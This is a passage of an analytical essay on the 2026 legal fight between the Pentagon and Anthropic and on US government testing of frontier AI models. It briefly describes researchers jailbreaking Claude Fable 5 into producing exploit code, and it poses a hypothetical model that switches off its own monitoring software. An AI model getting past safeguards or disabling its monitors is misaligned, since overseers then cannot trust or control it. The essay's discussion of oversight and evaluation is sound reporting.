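Trump's and Hegseth's posts show anger about the contract as well as the criticism. Both men accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin read as a complaint about public pressure because the private talks had been polite. But in the same sentence, Trump complained that Anthropic wanted to make the Pentagon obey its terms of service, and Hegseth demanded access to Claude for every lawful purpose.

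The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. It said that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials acted only when he refused the term. The best evidence for this argument is Hegseth's ultimatum. At a meeting on 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, he said he would designate Anthropic if it didn't accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on the 27th. Under that threat, Anthropic would have been designated for refusing the term even if it had said nothing publicly.

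Lin noted that the press had been covering the dispute for weeks before the meeting. She also cited a later court filing in which the government said it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the term would not have protected the company. That reading seems too strong, since lawyers wrote the filing months afterwards and described a fear about Anthropic, not what Hegseth would have done if Amodei had agreed.

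The two sides also disagreed about why Michael kept negotiating after the designation. Government lawyers said officials who wanted to punish speech would have broken off the talks. Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic in public while seeking a deal in private. Either explanation fits the emails, though the talks suggest that the Pentagon still cared a good deal about the term.

The government also relied on an internal memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly for not supporting Trump. The memo can't have influenced the designation, because the press published it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, and no evidence before Lin suggested that officials had seen it earlier.

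Lin concluded that the government had not shown it would have acted the same way without the speech. She held that the more lenient test for contractors did not apply because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract. She also held that Anthropic would have won even under that test. At the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

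### The evidence that officials were responding to a refusal

The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found a security risk based on Claude's past refusals, the dispute over a military operation and Anthropic's ability to enforce its limits through training. The majority feared that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

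These facts concern how Claude might behave, and they would worry a military buyer even if Amodei had never given an interview. The court had taken a similar view of the cause in April, when all three judges, including Henderson, described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation in an order declining to suspend it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

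The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different things. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the FASCSA designation. A fear that Claude might refuse an order in combat could explain why the Pentagon would remove it from military systems, but not why the Treasury had to stop using it, or why a company that sells boots to the Army had to stop using it for advertising.

The courts also disagree about the designations themselves, both of which rested mainly on Michael's memo. Lin found direct evidence of retaliation in the memo, while the majority, according to Anthropic, found no evidence of a retaliatory motive.

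A buyer may use a supplier's public statements as evidence of what the supplier will do. If Amodei had written that Claude would secretly disobey certain orders, the Pentagon would have had an excellent reason to remove it, and the First Amendment would not have required officials to ignore what he wrote. Amodei had instead said that military decisions belonged to the Pentagon and offered to help it change suppliers. Michael complained about Anthropic's hostility in the press but did not point to any public threat to interfere, so his complaint looks more like resentment of criticism than a prediction of how Claude would behave.

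### A refusal and an essay in the same week

Suppose the Coast Guard asks a company that makes boat-tracking software to let it share the data with any other agency. The company refuses on Wednesday and publishes an essay on Thursday about the danger of tracking fishermen. On Friday the Coast Guard cancels the contract. We can't tell from the timing whether it did so because of the refusal or the essay, since the cancellation came right after both.

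Other evidence could help show whether the refusal or the essay caused the cancellation. A draft cancellation from Wednesday evening would show that the refusal was enough without the essay, as would the cancellation of a contract with a rival that had refused quietly. The Coast Guard probably cared about the data if it offered to restore the contract in return for it, and about the criticism if it asked the company to take down the essay. An order to every port to stop dealing with the company would be harder to explain by the refusal than the cancellation of one contract.

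In Anthropic's case this evidence is mixed. Hegseth's ultimatum and Michael's continued negotiations suggest that accepting the term would have ended the dispute. OpenAI accepted it, published its own red lines and got a contract, so having public views on the subject did not by itself disqualify a supplier. But this comparison is weak because OpenAI was not criticising the Pentagon, and no frontier developer is known to have refused the term quietly. The officials' own words and the breadth of the first two measures, however, suggest punishment.

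Officials probably had both motives, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under the test Lin used, the government has to show that it would have acted without the speech. It could hardly show that for the government-wide ban or the ban on commercial dealings. The designations are a closer call, because the Pentagon had threatened one over the contract term and might well have carried out the threat even if the company had said nothing.

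The test also has a weakness: officials with the same motive could make retaliation much harder to prove by keeping hostile language out of their directives. In 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Lin's, found no retaliation in an executive order that a federal employees' union had challenged. The order had a security rationale, and the hostile remarks appeared only in a sheet of talking points. Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had put the hostile language in their directives.

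### Notice and a chance to respond

Anthropic also claimed that the government had denied it due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment requires before the government takes away someone's liberty or property. Damage to a company's reputation isn't enough unless the company also loses something it has a legal right to. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court found a violation where officials could post a person's name as an excessive drinker, which barred shops from selling that person liquor. Lin found both kinds of harm because the government had labelled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

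The government can sometimes act against a company before hearing its side. For example, a suspected terrorist group might move its money if warned of a freeze. To decide whether a case justifies acting first, courts weigh the harm to the company, the risk of a mistake that more procedure would prevent, and the government's interest in acting quickly.

FASCSA separately requires notice and a chance to respond before an exclusion, but the secretary can postpone both when national security is urgently at stake. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth determined that there was an "urgent national security interest". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) reports Anthropic's complaint that he did so in one conclusory sentence.

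Anthropic therefore learned the reasons late and answered them even later. In April it asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation (MLex, *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*, 2026), but the Pentagon reaffirmed it in June (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth threatens a designation if Anthropic does not accept the term | Lin's judgment |
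| 27 February | Hegseth announces the designation | Lin's judgment |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice | Bot Mutiny |
| 19 March | The Pentagon discloses Michael's memo | Bot Mutiny |
| 17 April | Anthropic asks the Pentagon to withdraw the designation | MLex |
| 3 June | The Pentagon reaffirms it | Foretek |

Anthropic knew from the ultimatum that it might be designated, but it had no chance to answer the factual case because Michael had not yet written his memo. Lin thought an earlier exchange would have mattered, because Anthropic could have corrected the memo's claim that the company could disable Claude during an operation. She also saw no urgency, since the Pentagon decides when to install each new version. Hegseth had given the Pentagon up to six months to stop using Claude, so it is hard to believe that the Pentagon couldn't wait two weeks for a reply.

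The D.C. Circuit majority rejected the constitutional claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest them afterwards. It treated the failure to follow FASCSA's procedure as harmless because earlier process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

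This makes some sense, because courts generally don't overturn a decision for an error that made no difference. If the court had sent this one back, the Pentagon might only have issued the same designation with a better memo. By June it had seen Anthropic's response and had not changed its position.

But by June the Pentagon was defending the designation in two courts, and withdrawing it would have meant giving up the case. Anthropic's evidence also led the government to drop its claim that the company could interfere with an installed model, so the reply changed the Pentagon's reasons but not the result. And if an official's determination is enough to make the error harmless, the officials who most need to hear the other side can most safely avoid doing so.

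The ruling is also hard to reconcile with a decision the same appeals court made five weeks earlier in a case brought by Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". As Lin explained in her judgment, the appeals court required the government in that case to show a particular need for urgency before skipping advance notice. The war with Iran might meet that requirement in Anthropic's case, although the Pentagon was using Claude in the war at the time.

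### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. The full court usually takes a case only if it raises a question of exceptional importance or if the panel's ruling conflicts with earlier decisions. Anthropic claimed both and, according to Bot Mutiny, made four arguments:

- The majority's reading of FASCSA gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive.
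- Hegseth skipped the notice and response that Congress required, and the error was not harmless.
- The ruling gives an American company less procedural protection than the court's precedents give alleged foreign terrorist organisations.
- The majority overlooked evidence of retaliation in Hegseth's own words, which Lin had found to be direct evidence.

*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the petition's warning that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

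A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Between them, they argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching. Neither argument bears much on the legal questions, but former security officials can credibly dispute that the exclusion made the country safer. Earlier in the case, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google had also backed Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse.

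The government had far fewer outside supporters. The America First Policy Institute says it filed the only outside brief supporting the government before the September ruling, arguing that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. In November, a think tank allied with Trump urged the full court not to rehear the case and cited Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose, according to Foretek (2026). Those statements are fair evidence that the technology is dangerous, but they would be an awkward reason to exclude Anthropic, which complains that it lost its government work for saying such things.

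According to Foretek, the government argued in its 18 November opposition that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. That argument is stronger for the statutory questions than for the constitutional ones. Hegseth's use of FASCSA was unusual, and the two courts interpreted different definitions of a supply chain risk. But the rules on retaliation and due process are the same whichever statute an official uses, and other contractors that criticise the government may need to know how those rules apply.

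The petition was still pending on 20 November, according to Morse. A decision to rehear the case would not by itself mean that Anthropic had won. Until the court acts, the FASCSA designation stays in force.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment too. Associated Press' *Trump administration appeals ruling that blocked Pentagon action against Anthropic* (2026) shows that the government's April appeal to the Ninth Circuit concerned only her preliminary injunction. In October, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in California after the permanent injunction, and no appeal of the final judgment is publicly known. The government ordinarily has 60 days to appeal. That period ended in late October if it began with the August order, or later if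 it began with the permanent injunction.

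## Government testing of frontier models in the United States

Government scientists at CAISI were still testing Anthropic's models while the government was defending the company's exclusion in court. No developer has publicly withdrawn from this testing over the political disputes, but there is some evidence that the White House has interfered with the testers.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI tests frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

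The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, outlined the arrangement in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from other agencies can take part in the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow tests on classified systems. CAISI and the developer share information, and the developer can then choose whether to improve the model. Nothing in the announcement lets CAISI delay a release or requires it to publish its findings.

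Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. If a tester asks a model to break into the software that runs a water plant and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked this time, but not whether the model could have done it. That matters because users sometimes find a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards, and a thief who stole the model could retrain it to stop refusing. The tester needs the model without safeguards to measure its abilities, and the finished product to measure how hard those abilities are to reach. Both measurements matter because a very capable model with excellent safeguards may be safer to release than a weaker one with none.

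CAISI can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without permission, as it did with DeepSeek's. For a closed model, only the developer can supply the version without safeguards, which is the most dangerous form of its product. A company would need considerable trust in the government to hand that over. One reason for caution is that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for hackers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

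### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The center kept testing models, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up the industry. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

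The government's testing center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, a name that reflects Trump's preferred term for AI. The first renaming was clearly influenced by politics, because Lutnick gave a political reason for it. Changes to the tests that resulted from either renaming are much harder to find.

The center's budget of $10 million a year is tiny compared with the revenue of the companies it tests. In August 2026, Anthropic was earning that much in under an hour and a half. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised government testers staff and "a significant compute allocation", meaning time on the company's computers. This would let them run more tests but also make them more dependent on a company they are supposed to examine. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to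 ABC News. Public money would be better for the center's independence than gifts from developers.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Axios reported that he held the job for four days.

According to MeriTalk's summary, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell gave a milder account in the conservative Daily Signal, writing that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

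The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, but not necessarily on why he lost it. The phrase "a different direction" does not explain the decision, and nothing in the department's statement contradicts the Post's explanation. That explanation also fits the timing. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk the month before, and Trump had posted in February that the government would not do business with the company again.

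Anthropic was Burns's most recent employer, so it is a little odd that the White House had to "realise" he had worked there. Perhaps the Commerce Department picked him without consulting the White House. Officials may also have had the more ordinary concern that someone who had just left Anthropic should not judge its models, which would be a respectable reason and would apply equally to someone from OpenAI or Google. But the department presumably knew about the conflict of interest when it chose him, and it did not mention one in its statement.

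The Post's account is therefore the most likely, though the department has not publicly confirmed it. If it is right, the government's main civilian testing unit lost its director because of the dispute with Anthropic.

### Claude Mythos and the May agreements

Other officials were drawing closer to Anthropic that month. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than human experts. It gave only about 40 organisations access. Mitchell notes that the NSA was reportedly using the model, even though the agency is part of the department that had just designated Anthropic.

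According to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026), Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, arranged to meet Amodei on 17 April to discuss Mythos. Some experts wondered whether Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to sell its product. But David Sacks, who had accused the company of fear-mongering, said people should take this warning seriously and called it "more on the real side". The British government's testers also found the model to be a "step up" from earlier ones.

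White House policy then changed quickly. By 4 May, officials were reportedly considering an executive order on cybersecurity and even the approval of new models before release. The next day, the Commerce Department announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* links the agreements to alarm over Mythos.

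The evidence that Mythos caused the change is circumstantial but fairly strong. Mythos stood out for its cyber capabilities, and the order that Trump signed on 2 June is almost entirely about cybersecurity. It does not mention biological weapons, a long-standing worry in the field. On 30 June Anthropic said it had worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order. Ten weeks earlier was 21 April, four days after the planned meeting with Wiles. Anthropic seems to have helped the White House design its testing policy after the Pentagon had shut the company out.

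Fall, by then CAISI's director, said the agreements with three of Anthropic's rivals would help the center expand its work. The administration also renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic when it could have let it lapse, which makes it less likely that officials signed up the rivals so that they could do without Anthropic. The new terms reflect instructions from Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan, so they presumably contain some political priorities. Outsiders cannot tell whether these affect the tests without seeing the text.

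The earlier quarrel over regulation affected the June order, if reports are correct. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. The version he signed twelve days later was less ambitious.

### The June order and the August framework

In Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop the classified benchmark that determines which models are covered and to design the voluntary framework for developers. The text in the Federal Register does not name CAISI and requires the three agencies only to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST. The order moved the main responsibility for cyber capabilities from CAISI, a civilian unit that published reports, to the NSA, an intelligence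 agency that works mostly in secret.

A developer could ask the government whether the order covers its new model. If it does, the government would have up to 30 days to review the model before it goes to trusted partners, which the government and the developer would choose together. One partner might be a power company that wants to find security flaws in its own network. The period in the order ends when the partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

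The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Agencies often do both, and the director must consult several other officials first, but the objection is stronger here because the standard is secret. A developer that disagrees with the result may be unable to check it fully, and outsiders cannot tell whether the director has treated similar models alike.

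On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline but would not reveal its contents, The Next Web reports. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The next day several companies went to Washington to discuss it, according to Forlini (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order does not require publication. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the secrecy, an official conceded that the framework was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it.

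| Step | Who decides | What outsiders can see | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the benchmark | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Nothing, because it is classified | Federal Register |
| Deciding which models are covered | The NSA's director, after consulting others | Not the threshold, which is also classified | The Next Web |
| Setting the terms of access | The three agencies, with developers | Nothing, though the framework is unclassified | Protect Democracy |
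| Choosing trusted partners | The government and the developer | Neither the criteria nor the government's list | Protect Democracy |

The order does not specify what happens if testing shows that a model is dangerous. If officials found that a model could black out a city, the order would give them no power to stop its release. They could ask the developer to wait, steer early access towards the companies most at risk, and help those companies repair their software. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for such repairs that Trump had also requested in the order. The unpublished framework may contain further provisions, but the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

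Trump also wrote that the order does not limit agencies' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. On 12 June Anthropic disabled both for all customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

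The government caused this suspension, though it did not order Anthropic to cut off everyone. Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Protect Democracy puts the time between the letter and the shutdown at ninety minutes.

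Officials had learnt that researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. If so, attackers could have got the same help from other models.

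Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". That would suggest the original alarm was excessive, but the public has only Anthropic's account of what CAISI concluded.

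The directive's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on a 2018 law allowing interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that could help foreign military intelligence. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests at least some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

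Given Anthropic's history with the administration, it is reasonable to ask whether the order was another punishment. The order was binding, came without a detailed explanation, and concerned something that competitors' models could apparently also do. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch. In August, Judge Lin later found that other officials had retaliated against the company for its speech.

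The evidence is stronger for a security motive than for a political one. The warning came from Amazon's research and concerned a real, if minor, bypass. The controls ended after 18 days, once Anthropic had fixed the bypass. DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. Anthropic had received an order rather than a request, but its model, Fable 5, was already in use around the world, while GPT-5.6 had not come out yet. That difference in timing doesn't explain why the letter to Anthropic was so vague. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it, and no public document shows a political motive. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

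The June framework looks less voluntary after this episode. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Trump's order does not authorise anyone to require approval, but in practice Fable 5 needed approval for those 18 days. Developers deciding whether to join the framework now know that Commerce might restrict their models under a different law.

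Anthropic did not object to government control as such. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Afterwards it promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards. It also proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what attackers can already do;
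- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easy it is to find.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. An agreed standard might have prevented the suspension, though developers have an interest in setting a high threshold for government action.

### Why CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, the Wall Street Journal reported that White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials and says the halt applies until the June order is implemented. *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026) gives national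 security as the reason. Neither of the last two outlets is a particularly strong source, but their accounts fit the order, in which Trump had given the classified work to the NSA a week earlier.

There are good security reasons for some secrecy. If the NSA published its benchmark, a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks the agency worries about most, and a developer could train a model to do well on the questions. If testers reported that a certain model can break a certain kind of bank software, criminals would know which model to jailbreak. Testers could delay the report until the affected bank had repaired its software, but the same weakness might exist in thousands of other systems.

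Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepts much of this case. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, he praised the NSA's expertise and warned of theft and sabotage by foreign governments. He still asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also pointed out that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's security flaws help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

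His point about DeepSeek is especially hard to rebut because anyone can download the company's models, so a warning about their flaws reveals little that a hostile government could not discover itself. There is even less reason for secrecy when CAISI measures how often a model repeats Chinese propaganda. In its own AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had told the center to publish such evaluations where appropriate.

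According to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026), Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Lutnick in August whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. He also asked why the center had reportedly removed documents about its agreements with developers. Khanna quoted a preliminary finding by CAISI and its British counterpart that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, so the halt may not have been complete by then. By November, however, the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research.

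That date makes it less likely that the halt was only a pause while officials carried out the order. They finished the framework in August, and three months later the center was still publishing nothing. A permanent policy of secrecy would explain this, and a lack of staff or leadership might too.

Some critics worry that officials could mute the center's findings to please the industry. Withholding them also spares the president, who has called the danger a hoax, from awkward results. But these benefits are weak evidence of why officials ordered the halt. Neither Budd nor Khanna attributed it to the dispute with Anthropic, and there is no sign that it applied only to that company's models. If anything, it hurt Anthropic in June, when a published evaluation of Fable 5's safeguards might have supported the company's case.

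### Chris Fall's resignation

Fall resigned in July, after three months as director. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary and that NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman took over as acting director.

The department's April statement, which Mitchell quoted, called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but did not mention a temporary appointment. The later explanation could still be true, since officials had needed to replace Burns quickly. Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. Fall may instead have left because the job had become less attractive. Within six weeks of Fall's arrival, Trump had put the NSA in charge of the classified benchmark, and officials then stopped Fall's center from publishing.

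There is little evidence for any of these explanations, and Fall's departure has no visible connection with Anthropic. He had come from government, so the objection that reportedly led to Burns losing the job did not apply to him.

### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the August framework, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the scheme. The national cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September the group sued in the federal court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction to speed up the release.

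The complaint calls the framework part of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, and that a company left off the list of trusted partners cannot find out why. It also compares the government with the private evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack and published their analysis within about six weeks. Those evaluators cannot know whether the government tests for the same kind of failure.

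Security is a weak reason to refuse this request, because Protect Democracy says it wants only the unclassified rules and terms, not the classified benchmark or the threshold. Commercial confidentiality is a more plausible reason, since the June order promises to protect developers' intellectual property and the freedom of information law exempts trade secrets. But officials could redact a company's secrets and still release the procedure.

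The complaint overstates what the framework does. It describes the executive branch as "deciding which models may be released, when, and to whom", but its best example, the Fable 5 directive, was based on export law and came nearly two months before officials finished the framework. The suit's effect would also be limited, because it seeks documents and would not change the rules if it succeeded.

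Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* says the group is also suing because the administration has retaliated against AI companies for their red lines. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the framework to reward or punish a developer. But the NSA, which decides which models are covered, is part of the department that excluded Anthropic. If its director treated Claude more harshly than a comparable model from OpenAI, outsiders would have no way to tell.

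### The Super Intelligence Force and the line to the White House

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, reports directly to him and Wiles. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists three leaders besides Jay Clayton: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo behind its designation.

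Trump told the force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and did not mention testing models. Still, one of Anthropic's main opponents in the government now helps to coordinate policy towards the whole industry and could influence the testers, though nothing published so far shows that he has tried.

Two former officials told the Associated Press about CAISI's informal line to the White House, but the published story does not name the office involved or describe what the staff have to report. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

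Critics of the arrangement told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the center's decisions or soften its findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, since a White House office that took an interest in the center might well defend its budget but might also want to see embarrassing results before anyone else.

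The informality is itself a problem because it makes interference harder to investigate. If Lutnick ordered the center in writing to withhold a result, Congress could ask for the order, but a remark on the telephone leaves much less to examine. The staff also have no permanent director to object on their behalf. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce one within weeks, but as of 8 November Raman was still filling the post while running the rest of NIST.

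The Associated Press compared the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Car buyers can look up the ratings, and a manufacturer that disputes one has to do so in public. A hospital choosing an AI model has no such results from CAISI, so it has to rely on the developer's own claims or on tests by private evaluators.

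## What makes an outside evaluator independent

The best-known outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that helped investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too closely tied to the leading AI companies. An evaluator can be independent of a company in some ways but not in others.

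### Five kinds of independence

Suppose a new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, and the developer asks an outside evaluator to examine the model before release. The public could still get a misleading report if the evaluator lacks any of five kinds of independence:

- money: the evaluator plays down the problem because it wants the developer to hire it again;
- staff and family ties: the lead researcher doesn't want to embarrass her husband, who trained the model;
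- access: the developer decides what the evaluator may test and leaves out the version that misbehaves;
- publication: the developer removes the finding from the report;
- political outlook: the researcher expects AI to be catastrophic, or thinks such fears are silly, and interprets an ambiguous log accordingly.

Developers' usual terms protect some parts of an evaluator's independence better than others. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays assessors in money or computing time and says the payment never depends on the result. OpenAI also says it lets outside teams use their own methods. But it has kept more control over publication. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant", which left it to decide what was relevant.

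A commercial contractor such as Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, presumably has fewer personal ties to the AI laboratories than METR does. But its clients pay it, and its defence work gives it a reason not to antagonise the government.

A rival laboratory has the expertise to evaluate a model and no wish to flatter a competitor. Elon Musk suggested in September that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, though Curi reports that some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely. OpenAI and Anthropic had evaluated the safety of each other's models in 2025. *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Mezha, reports that they published the results the same month Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools.

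Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, according to an unofficial summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. These mixed results suggest that competition doesn't necessarily make a test unreliable. But both companies had volunteered, and Anthropic did not test GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model.

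| Evaluator | Money | Staff and family ties | Access | Publication | Political outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (nonprofit) | No payment from AI companies, but free use of their models | Many, some of which it discloses | Developer decides | Publishes its own reports | Some donors have links to effective altruism |
| Booz Allen (contractor) | Clients pay | Presumably fewer | Client decides | Client presumably decides | Has a reason to please the government |
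| Accenture (paid by Anthropic) | Anthropic pays, and is also a business partner | Not publicly known | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic | No settled rules | Not publicly known |
| Rival laboratory | Gains if a competitor looks unsafe | Researchers move between companies | Competitor decides | By agreement | Varies |
| CAISI (government) | Mostly public money | Some from recruitment | Voluntary agreements | Halted in June 2026 | Answers to the administration |

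### The dispute over METR

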